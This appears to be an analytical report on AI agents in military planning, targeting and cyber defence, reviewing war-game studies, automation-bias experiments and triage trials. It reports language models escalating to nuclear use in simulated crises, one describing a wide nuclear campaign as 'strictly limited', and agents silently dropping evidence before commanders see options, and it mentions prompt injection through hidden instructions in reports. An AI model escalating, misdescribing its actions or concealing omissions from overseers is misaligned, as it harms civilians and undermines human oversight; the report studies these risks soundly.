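| Relational | Rival groups of agents write complete plans, and the commander chooses between them | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 |
| Adaptive | A small staff directs planning agents, whose plans other agents keep correcting as events unfold | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 |

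Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff and list among their key findings that it scored highest in every scenario. But in their appendix, the Relational Staff scored highest in the landing scenario. The appendix also gives the Adaptive Staff an overall average of 4.39, although its three scenario averages have a mean of 4.23. The other two staffs' overall averages match their scenario averages. The Adaptive Staff still ranks first with the corrected figure.

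A larger problem is that the scores measure how three language models rated descriptions of imaginary organisations, not how well any staff planned. The team then discussed the output in three workshops of about ten experienced officers each. The report found the differences statistically significant across 90 scores per staff design, but these came from repeated runs of the same three language models, which is more like asking three people thirty times each than asking ninety people. The existing type of staff was not among the options scored, so the report has no basis for another of its key findings, that small staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster than larger legacy organizations". Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative, and their main recommendation is, rightly, a campaign of experiments over several years.

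They also raise two good objections to their own proposal. Officers learn about a problem by planning for it, so a staff that receives a finished plan may be less able to improvise when the plan fails. And in the first, ambiguous days of a blockade, speed may matter less than restraint. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which Soviet submarine commanders held back, as a reason to keep people at the points where a local action could start a wider war. They still conclude that the Adaptive Staff is the better foundation, because it can move fast once the situation is clear. But a headquarters cannot easily change its structure during a crisis, and a mistake would do the most harm in the early days.

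### The contractor's case for "agentic warfare"

*The Agentic Revolution in War*, a sales document from Scale AI, makes the case for Thunderforge in more detail than any official source. The company argues that a plan for a whole theatre of war can take up to two years to write and then sits in a binder while technology and the enemy change. Small revisions take months. If an opponent does something unexpected, much of the plan becomes irrelevant just when there is no time to test a new one. Agents could rerun simulations whenever conditions change and keep a set of tested options ready. The company concedes that plans that update themselves from live intelligence are "not yet a capability".

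The paper argues that this would deter attacks, because an opponent that knows American forces can understand a situation and adapt faster will see less chance of success. Scale AI compares this to a chess game in which one side makes three moves for every one by the other. The analogy holds only while the opponent lacks similar tools, and the same paper warns that China is developing an AI "command brain". If both sides plan at machine speed, neither has an advantage in speed, and each has less time to work out whether the other is preparing to attack or to defend itself. A government that expects to fall behind might also strike before the gap widens.

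The paper's most technical claim is that agents will run hundreds of thousands of variations and identify the best response. More runs reduce random error in the result for a single plan, but they don't correct a simulation that, for instance, overstates how many missiles a ship can intercept. Searching through many plans can make such errors worse. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the simulation misjudges each plan's chance of success by a random amount with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest-scoring plan will then look about 16 points better than it is, because the search selects the largest overestimate. With 100,000 plans, the overestimate grows to about 22 points. Planners can reduce the problem by retesting the leading plans in a second simulation with different assumptions, so the number of independent models matters more than the number of runs.

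Scale AI also wants commanders to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and it uses these terms loosely. A planner who picks one of several options before anything happens is still in the loop on the action itself, but the agents have already chosen the sources and discarded some options. The company's slogan in *Thunderforge AI for American Defense* is that its agents work "always under human oversight", which could be true even if a commander never learns that a better option existed.

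The paper acknowledges that standard measures of AI reliability are immature, and that an enemy could hide instructions in a report or web page that an agent reads. It also warns that a model's explanation of its reasoning can conceal an error or manipulation, so commanders should not treat a persuasive explanation as proof. Elsewhere, however, it lists this kind of step-by-step reasoning among the features that make its alerting agents a "trusted partner".

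### Language models in simulated crises

A planning tool has to predict how an opponent will react, and its advice can push a commander towards force or restraint. Researchers have studied both by putting language models into war games. In one of the first such experiments, published in January 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models separately, using copies of each to run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated at times, often unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The study drew attention to the risk of escalation, but its models are now several generations old, and it had no human players for comparison.

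Later that year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and asked language models to simulate the same teams. The models and the experts agreed on much in broad terms, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. A planner who asked such a model how cautious and reckless opponents would react might therefore get much the same answer for both.

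In the most detailed recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither saw the other's choices before making its own. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that reached 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

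At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest action any of them took, returning to the starting position, accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

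All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The other two cases came from a rule that Payne added to represent accidents. With a small probability, the game replaced a player's action with a more severe one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme step short of all-out war, and the rule replaced it with all-out war.

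GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It was restrained without one and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation per game rose from 175 to 900. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a wide nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before time ran out, while describing the strikes as "strictly limited".

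The win rates alone are weak evidence that deadlines matter, because even if they made no difference, chance would produce a swing that large in either direction about 6 per cent of the time. The jump in escalation is more convincing. But Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. He would have to run the same story with and without a deadline to do that.

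### What the games can show about military advice

Some of the aggression came from the design of the games. Payne's scenarios told players that backing down could lose them their allies, or that an opportunity might not return, and one leader's briefing described that leader as unpredictable. Every game ended with a winner, by knockout or on the final balance between the two sides. A player that conceded territory to avoid a war therefore moved closer to defeat and gained nothing for the lives it saved. Payne suggests that the models' training may discourage capitulation, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler possibility is that they were trying to win a game that did not reward compromise. Rerunning the games with a heavy penalty for nuclear use on both sides would help distinguish these explanations.

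Payne's tournament also lacked human players. He calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but historical leaders faced real consequences, and officers or students playing the same game might also have escalated. Lamparth and colleagues gave people and models the same crisis, so their study is better evidence that models are more aggressive than experts. Payne's design is better for studying bluff and reputation, which develop over many turns.

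All these results come from models that developers have since replaced. The three in Payne's tournament behaved so differently under identical rules that his percentages cannot be applied to their successors. A command about to adopt a new model could still use his method, running the model through the same crises with and without deadlines to see whether its advice changes.

The games also differ considerably from Thunderforge, whose agents criticise plans for human officers and do not command anything. A model that acts recklessly when playing a president might still be a good critic of a logistics plan. Other projects are examining different roles. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, evaluates an AI opponent in a game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic, a use that she says has received far less attention than decision support. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy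 to Code* (2025), a NATO training centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled war game in November 2025 to find out whether people and language models can work together in one. Aggression is a fault in an adviser, but some may be useful in an AI opponent, since planners want to see how their plan fares against a bold enemy.

For a planning tool, Payne's findings on forecasting matter more than those on nuclear use. In games without a deadline, the models predicted their opponents fairly well. Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on the 1,000-point scale. The models did worse when the opponent's behaviour changed. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude interpreted this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear strikes and won. A plan based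 on the enemy's past behaviour can fail in the same way, and human intelligence services have often made this mistake.

The models' written reasoning was sometimes better than their conclusions. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's record of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a nuclear threat. Payne treats this as a failure to act on a warning, though the case is less clear because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, which the accident rule turned into war. In a stronger example, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and then escalated sharply. An officer who reads only the recommendation would miss such a doubt, and should not assume that the recommendation takes it into account.

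Hiding known flaws in draft plans would test a planning critic more directly than a war game. Experienced officers could write the plans and include errors such as a double-counted tanker, an overloaded port or an assumption that the enemy will not escalate. Teams with and without the agents would then review the plans, and scorers would count the flaws each team found and the sound parts it wrongly changed. A critic that finds eight of ten flaws but also raises 60 mistaken objections could slow a staff down.

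## Finding targets: the Pentagon's Agent Network

Agent Network brings AI agents closer to the use of force than Thunderforge does. Its agents are meant to give commanders options they can act on immediately, including strikes on targets, whereas Thunderforge's agents look for weaknesses in plans that a headquarters may carry out months later, or never.

### What the Pentagon has announced

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026. According to the department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The release says the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.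 The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project with three regional commands, covering the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America.

Two companies supply the technology. Palantir, a data analysis company, built the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that underlies Agent Network. Lumbra, a start-up founded in 2025 by a former CIA officer and a former special forces officer, makes software that coordinates agents. A month before the launch, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) described the project's aim as embedding agents in command systems such as Maven.

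The first uses are to be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", as Perez reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk. That phrase could cover anything from estimating where a missile launcher will move next to guessing which building an enemy will occupy. The CDAO project list gives a wider scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.)

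The project may still have few agents at work. The CDAO timeline starts with a common framework and puts "initial targeting agents" into use within the first year. In the latest news, Wheatley (2026), in *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI*, reported in November that the contractor Lumbra had raised $25 million and that its agents already run on a top-secret network. None of these accounts gives a figure for how often the agents' options are right. Most of the evidence on how such a system works comes from Maven, because it has been used in a war.

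### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the resulting software, which shows many kinds of intelligence on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

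Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. A user selects one, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, comparing the time to strike, the distance and the fuel required. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that they spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

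Palantir later added language models, which answer questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. A tool called Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but outsiders cannot check these figures.

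A comparison of staff numbers is better documented. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000. This is a large gain in output per person, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it does not measure how many targets either group misidentified.

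CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how similar software could speed up ammunition supply and the daily planning of air missions. It found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides and spreadsheets. An agent cannot read a spreadsheet it is not connected to, and a commander may wrongly assume that it has.

### From a sensor report to a commander's screen

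In the Maven demonstrations that CSIS describes, a person picks the detection that starts the process. An agent that scans continuously makes that choice itself, along with many later ones. In a hypothetical case, a commander tells an agent in ordinary language to look for mobile missile launchers, and a drone's camera then shows a truck with a long tube on its back entering a walled yard. Any agent with this task would face the same choices.

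| Stage | What the agent chooses | What the commander may never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | To follow up this detection out of thousands | A clearer detection elsewhere received no follow-up |
| Querying | To consult radar and intercepted calls, but not the list of protected sites | The list was available |
| Interpreting | To treat a radar reading of 45 miles per hour and a camera reading of 38 as the same truck | There may have been two trucks |
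| Judging relevance | To keep last week's report of launchers in the area and drop an older one about a well-drilling firm that uses the yard | The truck has an innocent explanation |
| Ranking | To put a strike in six minutes above two more hours of surveillance | A different weighting would reverse the order |
| Presenting | To write "probable launcher" and attach three options | How much doubt the agent met on the way |

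An officer could carefully check everything on the screen, find every statement true, and still approve a strike on a drilling rig.

Lumbra's software offers a partial safeguard. According to Wheatley, it traces every claim an agent makes back to the source data, so experts can check the claim before anyone acts on it. That would expose an invented or misread report, but it would not reveal the report about the drilling firm, because the agent made no claim about it. To catch an omission, reviewers need a record of the sources the agent could have queried, those it did query and the results it discarded. Nobody can read such a record in seconds, but the screen could show a short warning, such as "list of protected sites not checked", and reviewers could go through a sample of full records afterwards.

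### Whether a commander's approval is enough

The Pentagon's assurance that commanders make every decision depends on their having something to decide. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that with some agents they do not. Davidovic is a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa. Her argument applies to agents built on language models that combine intelligence or manage a battle where lives are at stake, and not to every military agent. It runs as follows:

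1. The main international proposals for governing military AI call for human judgement over the use of force. They disagree about its form, but at a minimum a person's judgement must be a key part of the explanation of why a strike happened, and of its justification.
2. Two things chiefly explain why a force strikes one target and not another: the intentions behind the operation, and the data that identified and assessed the targets.
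3. A language-model agent takes over the processing of both. It has *initiative*, because it decides what to look for next and when to consult a person. It also does the *interpretation*, working out what an instruction means and how conflicting reports fit together. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones, and its memory of past events affects how it reads new ones.
4. Human judgement elsewhere cannot make up for this. Developers and testers are too remote from any particular strike. People cannot follow the agent's choices in real time without the help of another AI system. The person who approves the strike reasons only about what the agent selected.
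5. Such agents therefore cannot meet the requirement for human judgement, even if a person approves every strike.

Davidovic compares the approving commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld his alibi. The officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

The comparison is apt, but it supports a weaker conclusion than hers. Few people would conclude from such a case that prosecutors never exercise judgement when the police collect the evidence. Many legal systems instead require the authorities to disclose evidence that helps the accused. An equivalent rule would require an agent to show the commander anything that counts against a strike.

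Commanders have always relied on other people to select the information they see. No general reads every intercepted call, and an intelligence officer decides what goes into the morning briefing. If this alone made a commander's approval meaningless, it would have been meaningless long before AI agents. The argument that agents make it meaningless must therefore rest on a difference between agents and staff officers.

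A commander can ask an officer why a report was missing and hold the officer responsible for the answer. A language model's account of its own reasons may have little to do with how it produced the result. Officers also work slowly enough for colleagues to notice a gap and object. But human analysts can't always explain their judgements either, and a well-designed agent logs every query it makes, which no officer does.

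How much initiative an agent has also depends on its design. Davidovic argues that even if engineers write explicit rules about when to consult a person, a language model will have to interpret them. This is true of rules written into the model's instructions, but conventional code can enforce a rule whatever the model outputs. For example, code could prevent the system from displaying any strike option until it has checked the list of protected sites and obtained an image less than a week old. Davidovic herself recommends control software that includes parts no language model interprets. Fixed checks will miss whatever their designers did not foresee, such as the drilling firm, so much of her argument still applies to agents that choose freely among many sources, but it applies much less to agents that fill in a set checklist.

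She thinks a ban on these uses is unrealistic. She mainly advises governments to stop treating human approval as the central safeguard, to develop better tests and oversight, and to limit how far human judgement may be removed from the outcome. This advice is sound even for readers who find her argument too broad.

### Would better information spare civilians?

Supporters of targeting software also reply that it could reduce civilian deaths. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, made this case after the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and used Maven heavily. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that he said people and machines both make mistakes, so a good team of the two would "drastically reduce the errors".

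On the first day of that campaign, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, summarises a preliminary Central Command assessment, which found that intelligence maps did not show that a former military building had long since become a school. According to his summary, the school was also on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision. But he calls AI's role in the strike unclear, and officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology.

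Supporters and critics of targeting agents can both use this case. An agent might have noticed the school if it had compared every proposed target with recent images, but if it had relied on the old map, it would have proposed the same building sooner, along with a ranked list of weapons. Much depends on whether the agent's instructions include searching for reasons not to strike, and whether the ranking rewards it for finding them.

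Speed can also increase the number of strikes. Suppose one strike in 100 hits the wrong target, and better information halves this rate. A force carrying out 100 strikes a day then makes one such mistake every two days instead of every day. But if the software also lets it carry out 1,000 strikes a day, it makes five mistakes a day. A tenfold increase is realistic, since CSIS describes the more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours against Iran as ten times what had been possible before Maven.

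The lower error rate saves lives if the force would have struck the same targets anyway, only more slowly, but the total harm may rise if speed leads it to strike targets it would otherwise have left alone. To show which is happening, the Pentagon would have to publish civilian deaths per strike and in total, with and without the software. In its accounting of the campaign, as Klare reports it, the White House instead listed the number of targets by type and described them all as legitimate, although journalists documented the destruction of civilian buildings.

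### Experiments on trusting a machine's identification

The value of human approval also depends on how often people notice that a machine is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they made ten identifications, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice said to come from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

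They did so in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested rather than still undergoing tests raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a sign that automation bias is greatest among people who know a little about AI. But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to accept help. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about who relies too much on advice than about who relies on it.

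In a second study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguished good advice from bad. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. They compared errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by eye.

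The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right, which lowers them. The researchers estimated that, in rounds with wrong advice, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but it means a promise of "rigorous testing" can make officers less critical.

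It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The public had answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were also more accurate in practice, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Because they were students, their results may not apply to experienced officers at the end of a night shift.

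According to the study, both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the AI's correct advice, leaving nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516.

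Rejecting a system's good advice can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification.

A commander using Agent Network would be in a worse position than these participants, who could see the aircraft for themselves. The harder rounds, in which one identifying feature was completely hidden, come closest to the commander's situation, but the researchers left them out of the error analysis because nobody could have verified the advice. The study also did not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. A more relevant experiment would give officers strike options from which an agent had dropped one decisive report, and count how many asked for it.

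### How long it takes to review 342 targets a day

Even an attentive reviewer needs time. Stanley said that American forces used Maven to strike "13,000 targets in 38 days", and the White House gave a similar count on 8 April. That averages about 342 a day, which fits a CSIS estimate, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks.

At ten minutes per target, reviewing 342 targets a day would take 57 hours, or about seven people working eight hours each. The 1,000 targets on the first day would take 167 hours, or about 21 people. A single commander approving all 342 targets in a 12-hour day would have about two minutes for each.

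Ten minutes per review is an assumption, and the real workload could be lower or higher. Planners probably chose many of the fixed targets long before the war and could review them in advance. But the count covers only targets that were struck. If staff rejected two proposals for every one they accepted, ten-minute reviews would take 171 hours on an average day.

Ten minutes may be enough to read a summary and look at an image, but it is hardly enough to find a report that an agent left out. An hour might be enough for that. At an hour per target, an average day would require 43 people, a small fraction of the 2,000 who supported the targeting cell in 2003. The armed forces can therefore review targets carefully if they use a little of the labour that Maven saves.

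The greater drawback is delay. An option that took seconds to produce would wait an hour for approval, and a mobile launcher might be gone by then. But a building will still be there, and outdated information about a building apparently led to the deaths in Minab. Commanders could set a minimum review time for fixed targets and allow a faster procedure for mobile ones.

### Keeping track of the agents

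Review becomes harder as the number of agents grows. According to Perez, the Pentagon wants to offer agents through a common network so that units do not have to build stand-alone tools. That would make it easier to keep a register of agents and withdraw a faulty one. Lumbra's platform is supposed to help by measuring each agent's performance before deployment and monitoring it afterwards.

The Pentagon is also encouraging its staff to build agents themselves. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon's software includes tools that let people with little or no programming experience do so. During the Iran campaign, Maven's peak daily use rose by 4,425 per cent, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

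In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an anonymous intelligence security official at the Pentagon, who has no direct role in Agent Network, described the enthusiasm for these tools. The official acknowledged that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. This is one person's opinion, but the official works in security and welcomes the technology. Most home-made agents will presumably do office work. The danger is that one of them summarises reports for a targeting agent, which then treats the summary as an ordinary source. An agent nobody has tested for targeting could then influence a strike.

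The models inside the agents also change. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language functions, including during the war with Iran. But in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had "already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

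To find out what the replacement changed, the Pentagon would have to run both models on the same past cases and compare what each one left out. Uninterrupted service would not be enough to show this, because two models can produce equally fluent options from the same intelligence while using different sources and discarding different reports.

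## Sorting and acting on cyber alerts

There is better evidence about agents in cyber defence than about the Pentagon's targeting agents, whose accuracy outsiders cannot check. Researchers have compared analysts working with and without an agent, and have tested agents on simulated attacks. Agents are fairly good at telling whether an alert is a real attack, but much less reliable at deciding what to shut down in response.

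### Why alerts outnumber analysts

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks, investigates signs of an attack and responds. Its central tool collects logs, which are computers' records of logins, connections and file changes, and raises an alert when events match a suspicious pattern. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a university centre where researchers worked as entry-level analysts. The first tier of staff there, made up of students, does the sorting, known as triage. They open each alert, gather background and either close it or pass it on. The second tier knows the network better, investigates in depth and chooses the response.

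The vast majority of alerts are not threats that need action, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). Real attacks are rare, which creates the same base-rate problem Patriot crews had, and much legitimate work looks like an attack. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a manager describes a language model that kept flagging nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft.

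The university researchers needed about 13 minutes to handle each alert by hand, and spent much of that time moving between tools that do not share data. At that pace, an analyst working an eight-hour shift without a break clears about 36 alerts. A centre that receives more can hire people, automate part of the work, or make its detection rules less sensitive and miss more attacks.

### From alert to verdict

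Banstola and colleagues built a triage agent around a language model that runs on the centre's own machines, so that sensitive logs stay inside the network. In one real case, the alert concerned a university computer that had contacted an outside address linked to known malicious software. The agent worked through it as follows:

1. It retrieved the network logs for traffic between the two addresses.
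2. It looked up the outside domain on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain, but none flagged its numerical address.
3. It searched a second set of logs for the internal address of the computer involved.
4. It matched that internal address to a particular device.
5. It found the device's owner in the university's directory.
6. It wrote a report with the evidence attached, concluded that the computer was probably compromised, and recommended isolating it and blocking the outside address.

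This agent only makes a recommendation, and an analyst reviews the report. An agent with authority over containment would also send the isolation command.

The review mattered in another case, where an alert warned of a possible attempt to slip commands into a database through a web server. The agent relied on the alert's label and VirusTotal, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. When the analyst told it to examine the traffic directly, the agent found a request for an ordinary image whose file name contained the word "Reverse", which had triggered the alert. It then changed its verdict to a probable false positive.

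The researchers timed themselves handling eight alerts, each both with and without the agent, and report that the agent saved about 40 per cent of the time. Their listed times add up to a saving of 36 per cent. The order made a large difference, because whoever handled an alert a second time already knew the answer. On first attempts alone, the average was about 16 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with the agent, also a saving of just over a third. But that compares different alerts, four in each group, and the researchers had built the tool themselves.

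### Microsoft's phishing trial

A much larger experiment concerns emails that employees report as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), James Bono of Microsoft tested his employer's product. He recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company and gave each 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Eleven of the 93 were malicious.

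The 52 analysts in the control group saw their emails in random order and had no help from AI. Another 56 first saw the emails that the agent had classified as malicious, with its verdict and a short explanation. The remaining 59 had the same ordering but did not know that an AI system had produced it. Pay depended on speed and accuracy.

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The trial also reported a 77 per cent improvement in verdict accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which rose from 0.53 to 0.93. This score combines precision (the share of emails labelled malicious that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious emails that analysts catch).

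Both results assume that the agent makes no mistakes, which was true of these 93 emails, and that nobody reviews the emails it judges harmless, which the product closes automatically. Under these assumptions, the assisted analysts needed to open only malicious emails, while analysts in the control group had to open eight or nine emails to find a malicious one. Bono attributes 83 per cent of the gain in speed to this filtering and 17 per cent to the agent's verdicts and explanations. A conventional email classifier that sorted the queue equally well would therefore provide most of the benefit.

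Bono also calculated a more pessimistic case, in which the agent has a precision and recall of 80 per cent, close to Microsoft's internal measurements, and a fifth of the emails are malicious. The gain fell to 3.1 times. With the less accurate agent and the original share of malicious emails, the agent saved a great deal of time and the F1 score improved by 48 per cent, but the share of attacks caught (recall) was no longer significantly different from the control group's.

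The agent also changed where analysts focused. Analysts using it spent 53 per cent longer on each malicious email than the control group, about 2.8 minutes against 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match the totals only as minutes.) To see how analysts responded to errors, Bono deliberately gave some emails a false verdict. When the agent wrongly labelled an email malicious, assisted analysts were about as likely to be wrong as the control group, at 54 and 48 per cent. Assisted analysts missed 46 per cent of the attacks that the agent wrongly labelled harmless, while the control group missed 17 per cent of the same kind of attack.

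Bono concludes that people add little by reviewing emails the agent considers harmless, since they tend to agree with it. But if the system closes those emails unseen, nobody catches the attacks among them. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, and the agent has the 80 per cent precision and recall of the pessimistic case. It closes about 880 emails, including 24 attacks. Reviewing them all would take assisted analysts some 26 hours and catch about 13 of the 24, or one attack every two hours. Some organisations would find that too much time for the result, though a bank or a defence ministry might not. Reviewing a random sample with the agent's verdict hidden would take less time, and would at least give an estimate of how many attacks the agent is letting through. These reviewers would need a second opinion, because the control group wrongly flagged about a third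 of the harmless emails.

### The Cloud Security Alliance study

The phishing trial covers one quick, repetitive decision. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tests longer investigations of alerts that need a person's judgement. The alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 analysts to work either manually or with an agent made by Dropzone AI. Each analyst investigated two simulated cases, one of unauthorised access to cloud storage and one of a series of failed logins. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the analysts working manually had two standard commercial tools, Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel. This makes the comparison fairer than if they had worked without software.

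Analysts with the agent finished 45 per cent faster in the first case and 61 per cent faster in the second. The alliance also reports that they were 22 and 29 per cent more accurate. Virtualization Review gives accuracy rates that show a smaller advantage. Analysts scored 97 per cent with the agent and 86 per cent without it in the first case, and 85 and 81 per cent in the second, relative gains of 13 and 5 per cent. The alliance's larger figures may reflect scores against the experts' model answers, which the study also used.

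Dropzone had an interest in the result. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025) credits the findings to both organisations and quotes Dropzone's chief executive. It states that Dropzone is a corporate member that "supports the project" but has no influence on the content, and that the alliance's own researchers analysed the data.

The alliance also claims that the agent helps analysts resist fatigue. Over two tasks, the completeness of investigations fell by 29 per cent in the control group and 16 per cent in the assisted group. But two tasks are far shorter than a night shift, and the cases differed. Both cases were alerts that someone had already escalated, so the study provides little evidence about the harmless alerts that fill most of an analyst's day.

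### Recognising an attack and knowing when to act

An analyst can correctly judge that a machine is infected and still cause damage by disconnecting it, for example while it is processing the month's salaries. Containment is justified only if it targets the right machine and prevents more harm than it causes. A test that scores only verdicts on alerts does not measure whether a response meets these conditions.

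An error rate that is acceptable for sorting alerts can be unacceptable for acting on them. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test with 794 simulated cases, an agent recognised 97.1 per cent of real attacks and correctly rejected 73.4 per cent of false alarms, which is within the 70 to 80 per cent range the paper gives for human analysts. If the agent only passes its verdicts to analysts, it saves them almost three quarters of the work they would waste on false alarms. If it isolates a machine whenever it believes an alert, it disconnects a healthy machine in about one of every four false alarms.

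Newer models show a similar gap between finding problems and dealing with them. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models disk copies from ten servers that the team had attacked using realistic methods. Each model had to reconstruct the intrusion and write a repair plan. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4 per cent on average across detection and planning. Every model scored higher on detection than on planning, and for GPT-5.5 the difference was 34.7 percentage points. Models tended to propose the obvious first repair and leave out the rest, and they often overlooked the hidden changes that let an attacker return. No model found and fixed everything on any of the servers.

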